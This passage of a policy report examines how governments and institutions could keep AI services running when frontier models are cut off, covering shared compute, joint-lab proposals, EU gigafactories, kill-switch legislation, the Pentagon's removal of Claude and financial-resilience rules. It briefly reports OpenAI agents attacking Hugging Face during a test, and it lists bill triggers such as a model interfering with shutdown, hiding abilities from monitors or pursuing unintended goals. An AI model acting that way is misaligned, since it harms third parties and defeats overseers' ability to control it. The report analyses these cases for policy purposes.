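| CalCompute | None until the legislature provides it | Not yet designed | Not yet decided | None |

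### What Lux could do in an emergency

Lux is the most promising of these as a backstop. Each server has eight chips with 288 GB of memory apiece, or 2,304 GB in all. GLM-5.2 needs 1,786 GB at full precision, so a single server could run it. Genesis's half of Lux's yearly time equals about 200 servers running around the clock. At 32 simultaneous requests per server, vLLM's cautious limit for Nvidia chips, they could handle 6,400 at once. An agency with 10,000 staff might need 500, so those servers could support about a dozen such agencies.

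The public system couldn't replace a commercial lab for the public. If one person in a hundred had a request running at any moment, a system that could run 6,400 requests at once would serve 640,000 people. Anthropic described Fable 5 as available to hundreds of millions.

A federal laboratory might also have to avoid GLM-5.2 because it is Chinese. OLMo would be easier to approve and much easier to run. Its 32-billion-parameter version takes up 64 GB and fits on one of Lux's chips, so the same machine could serve many more people. However, OLMo scores well below the best open-weight models of its size on most of the tests in the Apertus comparison. It could probably draft and summarise letters for an agency, but would be a poor choice for investigating a break-in.

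The harder problem is that an emergency service would have to interrupt Lux's current users, who are designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows. AMD also has a claim on half of the machine. Oak Ridge would have to let outside agencies connect to a system it built for approved scientists, then keep staff on call to support them. The Department of Energy could settle much of this beforehand by installing a model, agreeing which agencies could use it and running a drill once or twice a year. That would cost far less than building another Lux, and it would give at least some federal offices a warm standby.

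## Proposals for a jointly owned international lab

Drills on Lux could protect some American agencies, but they wouldn't help a ministry in Madrid or Seoul. Most governments can't afford to train a leading model alone, so some researchers want them to share one. One detailed design leaves out the United States, and another puts it in charge.

### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Spain and Switzerland combine their national AI projects in one company. Its precedent is the aircraft maker Airbus. In the late 1960s Europe's manufacturers were each too small to compete with Boeing, so France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, pooled their money and divided the work.

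Tan and colleagues think middle powers are repeating with AI the mistake plane makers made before Airbus. One government spends $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre, its neighbour does much the same, and neither gets close to the leading labs. National labs have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but little experience of turning research into products, so hardly anyone uses their models. Backing a private company has other drawbacks. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in 2025. The American chip maker AMD bought the Finnish company Silo after Silo benefited from public supercomputers.

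They compare five ways for a country to get frontier AI:

| Method | Competitive with the leading labs? | Creates public value? | Protects sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import private models | Yes | No, companies keep most of the value | No |
| Import open models | Partly, because they are cheap but not the best | Yes | Partly, because developers abroad still make them |
| Back national companies | Partly, with some success among business customers | Partly, without public accountability | Partly, because foreigners may buy them |
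| Fund national labs | No, apart from a little public-sector use | Yes | Yes |
| Fund research consortia | No, because they have the wrong incentives for making products | Yes | Yes |

These sovereignty ratings depend heavily on where a model was developed, but in an emergency it matters more who holds a working copy. Hugging Face had imported GLM-5.2 and could still run it when the hosted models refused, so importing open models is better as a backstop than the table suggests. The top marks for national labs are generous, since Apertus runs on American chips. Tan and colleagues worry that a government could order a chip maker to use a hidden kill switch, but they don't include chip making among the joint company's tasks.

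### Ownership, products and budget

Each country would choose an organisation to take part, which could be a private company such as Mistral, a public lab such as Japan's RIKEN, or a regional alliance. Governments could also buy shares. Tan and colleagues leave the legal form open and suggest an Airbus-style merger, a cooperative like Visa in its early years, or a looser federation in which members keep much of their independence.

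The joint company would handle pre-training, the long first stage of training that uses most of the computing power. It would also share chips and experts among its members and sell access under one brand, with "one API, not twenty" (an API is the interface other software uses to send requests). The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these organisations to national airlines, which own and fly the planes that Airbus builds.

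This division of work would make the company useful as a backstop, though it isn't designed as one. If Spain's organisation owned its adapted model and ran it in Spain, it could keep serving Spanish hospitals when the joint company's servers failed.

An appendix suggests that a country could regulate its national organisation as a public utility and require it to offer everyone affordable access. The regulator could presumably also require it to keep spare capacity for emergencies, but the appendix doesn't discuss this.

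The proposal gives no total budget, but it puts the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion and advises the company not to start with one. Instead, ten people would spend three months building a first product from existing open models, using about 100,000 chip-hours at a cost of about $150,000. Those chip-hours are a sixtieth of what the main Apertus training run used. They would be enough to adapt a model and test whether people want it, but far too few to train a large one.

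Anthropic's share sale and computing commitments show that private funding for frontier training has continued to grow, which weakens part of the financial argument for a joint lab. Tan and colleagues thought in 2025 that this funding had begun to taper off, which would have made it easier to catch up. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) described the team as "actively incubating the idea" with partners, so the project was still far from being a company with members and computing hardware.

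### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge starts from the rising cost of computing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates what each generation of models will cost if past trends continue. The generation names are his labels for steps in scale, not forecasts of particular OpenAI products:

| Generation | Training run | Building the cluster | Chips in the cluster (H100 equivalents) | Date of training |
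|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 | 2022 |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 | About 2025 |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million | About 2028 |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million | About 2030 |

The cluster costs about ten times as much as one training run because its owner can reuse the machines. Belfield expected the later steps to be beyond almost any company. Anthropic's commitments suggest that he underestimated what investors would pay for. But they strengthen his other point, that a middle-sized country can't keep up alone. He accepts that the case for pooling weakens if more computing power stops producing better models, or if developers learn to train well on scattered machines.

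Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies joined that programme in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to the planes. Belfield points out that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build one cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster for the next model, and decide every year or two whether to continue. Eventually chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or perhaps exclusively, so private labs would have to join it or build smaller models.

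Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A national project comes first on security against theft because a state can impose strict rules on its staff. Private projects come first on feasibility because they already exist, and the allied project is the least feasible.

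These rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The allied project does well largely because he expects partners to demand evidence and object to reckless plans. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult its partners, so their influence would depend on how much the US needed their money, chips and researchers. None of his seven qualities covers whether people can still use the system in an emergency.

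### If Washington or an American lab cut access

Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. Members could send requests to the model there. Alternatively, the partnership could deliver the weights to licensed organisations in each country, as an enrichment plant ships uranium fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

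The entries below are judgements about what would happen, assuming that the Airbus-style company already runs its own or open-weight models in its members' data centres:

| Event | Airbus for AI | Belfield's partnership, model in the US | Belfield's partnership, weights in member countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American lab withdraws its models | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless the shared model has the same flaw | Keeps running, unless the shared model has the same flaw |
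| Washington bars foreign users | Keeps running | Stops | Might run, perhaps illegally and without updates |
| Washington also stops chip sales | Runs on installed chips | Stops | Might run on installed chips |

The Airbus design would clearly protect members better than Belfield's partnership against an order like the one in June 2026. That order applied to the technology wherever it was hosted, and members of Belfield's partnership would be running technology that Americans had helped to build and still controlled. A treaty could promise allies continued use, but they would want that promise before paying for the first cluster. Belfield himself mentions the discouraging precedent of the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada gave research and scientists, only for the United States to deny them access to the bomb after the war.

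The partnership offers better protection against trouble at a single company because its members would have their own frontier model. But the pilot would work with the leading labs rather than compete with them. If one of those labs also supplied the filters or the test environment, the shared model could fail for the same reason as that lab's own model.

Belfield writes that if Washington excluded its allies, they could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip industries with British and Canadian researchers and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. This would be a stronger version of the Airbus plan because its members would control much of chip manufacturing, though American companies still dominate chip design. He calls it "very much a second-best alternative". East Asian countries depend on the United States for defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could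 replace that protection.

### The computers Europe already shares

European governments already jointly own supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. It also lists 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller branches called antennas. The factories give companies and researchers computing power and support, and the support is free for start-ups and small firms.

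Users apply for time on the supercomputers through periodic calls, which suit a planned research project much better than a hospital that lost its software overnight. The factories are also scattered in the way Tan and colleagues criticize. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) invited bids to coordinate them. The budget is €25 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026). That could pay for shared procedures and perhaps an emergency plan, but not for many chips.

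The planned gigafactories are much bigger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. At the per-chip speed of the Swiss supercomputer, 75,000 chips could repeat the main Apertus training run in a little over three days, if the software kept them all busy. A large site would have about as many chips as Belfield estimates for a GPT-5-generation cluster, but they would be newer and faster than the H100s he assumes. Europe could therefore train good models there, but probably not the best ones by the time the sites open.

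The EU's planned AI gigafactories are still mostly unfunded. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the European Commission hopes to raise €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and its members and at least €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future, only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, and the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 governments have pledged a total of about €3 billion. Roughly €4 billion of the €10 billion in public money is therefore firm or pledged.

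The public money will buy computing time, so governments will be more customers than owners of the gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Researchers, public bodies and companies in the participating countries will be able to use the sites, with a focus on smaller firms.

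EuroHPC's launch announcement and call page mention no share reserved for emergencies. The contracts could still include one, since the winners have not signed them yet. If public buyers set aside 1% of the planned chips, they would have 6,000, enough for 750 eight-chip servers. At 32 requests per server, as in the estimates for Lux, these could handle 24,000 requests at once. That would serve 2.4 million people if one in a hundred had a request running at any moment. Researchers could use the same chips between emergencies if they agreed to give them up within minutes.

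A gigafactory could host an independent model during an American cutoff, but it would still depend on American suppliers for chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the chips remain American. These letters can't override a US export order. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, had already raised the wider issue in March in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

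### The sovereignty package of June 2026

Nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a broader plan to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, 2026) describes two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, as well as an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned against depending on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running", which is close to the argument for a backstop.

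Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that the large sums in the package, such as €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and gigafactories, are mostly targets for money the European Commission hopes to attract.

Procurement could have an effect sooner. Under the EU plan, public bodies would favour European firms in their most sensitive cloud and AI contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026). Jahangir (2026), in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, reports plans to bar cloud companies that fail new sovereignty tests. This would give European suppliers the customers they need to improve. But a hospital that switched from a single American supplier to a single European one would still have no backup system.

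### Another lab in the race

A new frontier lab would add to the overall risk of harm because its own safeguards could fail. It would also compete with existing labs, which might push them to move faster.

The Airbus plan is very vulnerable to this objection. Tan and colleagues want the company's survival to depend on competing with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, and they want its managers to follow customers rather than politicians. Belfield blames this kind of pressure when private labs release models too quickly. Public shareholders might tolerate a delay better than private ones, but a company that needed sales to survive would still be tempted to hurry. Tan and colleagues say little about safety outside the utility appendix, where they propose a small charge on revenue to pay for independent audits.

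Belfield proposes reducing the number of labs through a partnership that could gradually absorb the private ones, leaving one leading Western project instead of perhaps four. With a clear lead over China, the partnership would have time to test each model properly.

That lead may be too short. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind at hacking, and a partnership that saw China so close could feel much the same pressure that OpenAI feels from Anthropic. China might also treat a merged Western project as a threat. Belfield thinks including allies would help, since a government can't easily plan a surprise attack in secret when several others share the project. This is plausible, but nobody has had a chance to test it.

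Merging the labs would also concentrate power. Belfield concedes that one project would try fewer approaches, become more bureaucratic and need strong oversight from Congress and the courts. He replies that a handful of technology companies already hold this power, and that rising costs will concentrate it further anyway. That is a fair answer to people who hope for a market with many frontier labs, but it doesn't help the customers of a merged project, who would have no rival lab to turn to if its only model had to go offline.

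Theft is another danger for both designs. When Belfield wrote, no lab met the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, which should stop criminal gangs. Higher levels could mean intrusive vetting and cramped, windowless offices, which many researchers would refuse. More partners also mean more people who could leak. The most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project may have been Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen. The Airbus-style company could avoid theft by publishing its weights, but then it couldn't withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

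### Does a backstop have to be at the frontier?

Most of the people who lost the use of a model in 2026 did not need another frontier model. Fable 5's users went back to Opus 4.8, and Hugging Face's engineers read their log with a model several months behind the best. The main exceptions are teams that hunt for unknown software flaws and outsiders who need to check a leading lab's model.

Much of the objection about racing therefore applies to a lab that tries to lead, not to a joint body that keeps older models running. The first stage of the Airbus plan, in which a small team offers existing open models, would provide much of the backstop that ordinary services need. The later stages would add most of the cost and competition.

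Hosting other people's models may not always be enough. If China restricts the release of weights, as its draft export rules might allow, the supply of good new models could shrink. Members could prepare by learning to train a model together and deliberately staying about a year behind the frontier. Neither proposal suggests such a lab, but it would put little pressure on the leaders and could learn from attacks that others had already suffered.

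The lab's models could still do harm even if they stayed a year behind. By the summer of 2027, a model a year behind could match Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The lab would need serious safeguards of its own, or would have to leave the most dangerous hacking skills out of its models.

The joint model might also struggle to find users. Tan and colleagues argue that public models need a good product and real customers, or they end up like the national models that nobody uses. A model kept only as a reserve would have the same problem. Public bodies could help by using the joint model every day for work such as translation and summaries, where a year's lag matters less.

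### Voting, national shares and leaving

Belfield describes three voting rules that members could use: unanimity, one vote per country, or extra votes for countries that pay more, as in the International Monetary Fund. He thinks each rule risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to keep the final decision.

Tan and colleagues want the joint company to move as fast as a single lab, so they would start with a few members. Even a small board might need days to agree in an emergency, and the June order gave Anthropic no notice. The national organisations in the Airbus plan could avoid this delay if each were allowed to switch on its own copy without a vote. Members would still need to agree beforehand on who could borrow whose chips.

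Dividing up the work causes other disputes. At Airbus, Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail sections. Tan and colleagues want countries to specialise in AI too, but without permanent quotas, because governments would use them to protect their own companies. They cite the European cloud project Gaia-X and the battery maker Northvolt as warnings about politically driven projects. However, a parliament may be reluctant to pay for a lab if its country isn't guaranteed any jobs. Specialisation also weakens a backstop, because if only one member knew how to repair the model, a strike or change of government there could leave the others unable to fix it. At least two members should be able to do each essential job, even though this costs more.

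The gigafactories show how slowly governments can move even after they agree on a goal. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. It extended this to 3 December for one group of projects and then, El Derecho reports, to 30 December. The other group got until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites should open within 18 months of the selection, so some may not be ready until late 2028. By Belfield's estimates, the cost of a frontier training run could rise tenfold between 2025 and 2028.

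Antena 3 reports that nine EU governments pledged nothing for the gigafactories, and that the Dutch government said in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. In an emergency, though, a Dutch hospital might need the machines as badly as a Spanish one. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that lasting arrangements for sharing fisheries and irrigation systems define who may use the resource, match what people take to what they contribute, and punish rule-breakers with penalties that increase gradually. A joint lab could apply this by charging non-members for emergency use, and by moving a member that missed a payment down the queue before cutting it off.

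Members also need to know what happens when one of them leaves. If a departing country could keep the latest weights, it might leave once the others had paid for training. If it had to delete them, it would depend on the consortium much as it now depends on an American lab. One compromise would let it keep the versions it had helped to pay for, without later updates. The company might also close, since Tan and colleagues want a planned shutdown if it misses its milestones. Hospitals that relied on it would then need the right to keep the last model, and somewhere to run it.

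## Laws that shut systems down and rules that require a replacement

A hospital that wants the right to keep a model has to get it from a contract or a law. Lawmakers, however, have worked mostly on powers to stop AI models. Officials in the United States and the European Union have gained several such powers and may soon gain more. The clearest duties to prepare a replacement apply to banks and other financial companies.

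### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices, to develop. The company must also sell access to the system and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The main Apertus training run used about $12 million worth of computing power by the estimate above, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

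Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring each of these companies to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Anthropic showed in June that it could already switch off a model for everyone within hours. The bigger change is that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do this, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

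The Secretary would first have to find that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so customers could lose the model for a week before the company got its first answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

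The bill mentions a backup system once, in a graduated set of responses that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. One response is to move operations that depend on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the section on emergency orders refers to a different list, which contains only the four ways of stopping a model. That list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably still order a move to a backup, but the bill doesn't require anyone to build one. The company would have to tell users about the order only as far as practicable, and the bill sets no notice period.

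One small change that would help is requiring each lab to keep an earlier model running and to test that customers can switch to it. An earlier model was all that most Fable 5 users needed in June. This wouldn't protect customers if a shutdown order covered everything the lab sells.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill might not have applied to either event Lieu gave as a reason for it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quotes him citing the attack on Hugging Face and the weak guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A jailbreak that gets a model to write exploit code for a user also doesn't clearly match any of the four incidents.

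The bill also could not have covered Fable 5 before January 2027 if the revenue test applies to each model separately, because the model came out in June 2026. As thezvi notes, every new model would then start out exempt, although the first day may be the most dangerous. The department could fix this, since it would have to update the definitions every year.

Downloaded copies of open-weight models would mostly escape too. This leaves a real gap in the bill's protection against a dangerous model, but it would let a hospital keep using GLM-5.2 as its backstop. The bill also exempts models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which might include some public models.

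In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the commerce secretary a similar power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power might cover the kind of internal test that the Kill Switch Act leaves out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was rewriting it in November. Her changes concern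 state laws, incident reports and audits, and the published descriptions include no duty to keep a replacement.

Neither bill is certain to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven related AI bills a House committee approved in July had reached the floor. But the government doesn't need a new law to stop a model, since it used export controls to do so in June.

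### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The procedure is gentler than the American one because the Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order. Customers might therefore learn of a problem before they lose the model. But the provisions on these orders don't require the Commission or the provider to find customers a substitute, and an order to withdraw a model could remove it from every EU hospital that uses it at once.

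A public model could be subject to the same power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The first large Apertus model used about two-thirds of that, so the bigger version 2.0 may well exceed the threshold. The Commission could then require changes to a model that European agencies were keeping as a backup. That would be reasonable if the model were dangerous, but the agencies would need another backup.

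### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon has removed a frontier model from its systems, and the process shows how long a planned replacement can take. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use.

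On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic's restrictions did what the company intended, but the Pentagon thought they blocked legitimate work, so whether this counts as a safeguard failure depends on who is judging.

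The Pentagon already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on its general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Classified work took longer, and its fast-tracked migration was still under way in September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department later confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

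The move took about seven months. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* attributes the extra month to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps plan strikes and choose targets. Claude was built into Maven, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in its operations against Iran until shortly before the removal was complete. The Pentagon has not said which model replaced it, but according to Punto Informatico it was almost certainly one of OpenAI's.

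The Pentagon has more money and more alternative suppliers than most organisations, so seven months is a warning to everyone else. Adding another chatbot to a portal is fairly easy, but replacing a model inside software that people use for life-and-death decisions means rebuilding the connections and testing the result. Hegseth had found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to switch. That was sensible, though it makes the urgency harder to believe. Customers in June got no transition period, and the Kill Switch Act would not guarantee them one.

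### What the courts have said

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under both. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them. That law applies only when an adversary sabotages or subverts a system, and Anthropic had only enforced the limits in its contract. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

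The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld that designation 2–1. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only hostile or deceptive manipulation and that the majority's reading would let the government punish any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

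The ban therefore remains in force for Pentagon work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their concern that the ruling will discourage labs from adding safeguards. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

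If the ruling survives, it could also affect whoever supplies a backstop. National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could cover a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or send out updates. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid both problems. But developers have trained refusals into most of these models too, and the court treated Anthropic's training as manipulation. A public model with careful guardrails could be at risk for the same reason, though no court has considered such a case.

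### What European banks must prepare

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to plan for the loss of their technology suppliers. It covers digital services that suppliers provide on a continuing basis, which seems to include hosted AI models.

DORA's strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the company's finances, services or legal compliance. For each such service, a bank needs an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and its data to another supplier or back in house, and test the plan. The contract must also require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

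That transition period would help if a lab raised its prices or dropped a product. It would have been useless in June, because Anthropic couldn't have kept a contractual promise to serve a German bank after the US government ordered it to cut the bank off.

DORA also deals with concentration risk, the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier. Before signing a contract, a bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already buys other important services from the same company or a closely connected one. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of using different suppliers, but it doesn't have to use them and could conclude that a second model costs too much.

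Finally, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial system. One of them then inspects the supplier and recommends changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. Unlike the other stopping powers, DORA requires regulators to give banks time to carry out their exit plans.

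The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. AI labs are largely absent from the list, though Google's parent company also develops Gemini. The cloud companies resell other labs' models too, so supervisors can partly see how those models reach banks, but overseeing Amazon's cloud would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

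### How Britain's regime differs

Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. Designated suppliers must follow binding rules, whereas European supervisors mostly make recommendations. A designated supplier must test whether it can withstand severe disruption, report serious incidents and prepare for the end of its services, including their transfer to someone else where applicable.

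This last duty could be valuable if it applied to an AI lab, which might then have to show in advance how a bank could move its prompts, test results and records to another model. But a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and asked the Treasury to designate important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

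Whether or not the Treasury acts, British banks must set the longest disruption they could tolerate for each important service and stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. This is a good rule for a backstop because it applies whatever causes the disruption. It would be better still if regulators told banks to test for the sudden loss of an AI model.

### A bank loses its fraud model at noon

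Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses a hosted model to screen payments for fraud, and the model goes offline. The bank has classed fraud screening as an important function, so DORA's strictest rules apply.

| When | What DORA requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before Tuesday | A register of suppliers, an assessment of concentration risk, a tested exit plan and yearly tests of continuity plans | Whether the replacement is hot, warm or cold |
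| Noon | Use of the continuity plan | Whether to release, delay or refuse payments |
| Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | A first report to the supervisor | Who, if anyone, will supply another model |
| Within 72 hours of the first report | A second report | When normal screening must return, beyond the bank's own target |
| The following weeks | A final report and, if necessary, a move to another supplier | Whether that supplier has room or has failed for the same reason |

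The bank probably has a fallback. Financial companies have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a US Treasury report cited in *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bank may still have an older, simpler system, but that system could be much less accurate.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments an hour. The hosted model flags 500 of them for staff to check, and 50 reviewers, at 12 payments an hour each, can check 600. If the older system flags 3,000, the reviewers fall behind by 2,400 an hour and have 12,000 unchecked payments after five hours. The bank can't hold instant transfers for review, because EU rules require them to arrive within ten seconds. It would have to refuse many honest customers or let more fraud through.

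An open-weight model on warm standby could avoid most of this if the bank had already tested it on old payments and set its thresholds. DORA gives the bank a reason to prepare such a model but doesn't require it. A bank could instead write an exit plan that moves the work to a second American lab over three months, and test each step successfully. That plan would satisfy someone who expected an orderly change of supplier, but it would help little at noon on Tuesday, and not at all if Washington had suspended both labs.

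A bank could also name a public model in its exit plan. But a supervisor should accept the model only if its operator has promised the bank enough capacity, because other banks might have named the same fallback.

The AI Act adds little here. Its rules for high-risk systems list backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust, but the high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

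### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

Hospitals and town halls don't have to follow DORA, so protecting them would require a wider rule. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and water. American law reserves this status for systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

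ARI makes a reasonable case that AI qualifies as critical infrastructure. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. Many AI tools, in government and elsewhere, rely on a few models, so one compromised model could affect all the software built on it. ARI also cites Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates as evidence that AI's physical equipment is already a target. The White House declined in 2024 to create separate sectors for space systems and biotechnology, partly because other sectors and rules already covered much of the risk, but ARI argues that no existing agency has comparable authority over AI.

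The designation would give the sector a lead federal agency, a place in the national risk plan and a channel for sharing intelligence about threats. Companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours under a 2022 law. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, though for different events. Earlier reports might help a victim like Hugging Face find out who had attacked it. But the 2022 law covers cyber incidents, so a lab that withdrew a model that was working properly on government orders might not have to report it.

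ARI also wants research grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and security standards for data centres. None of its recommendations would fund an alternative model or require anyone to keep one ready. This is odd, because ARI worries about concentration and cites a government warning that users of the same model can fail together. Its recommendations would make the few existing suppliers harder to attack but would not make customers less dependent on them.

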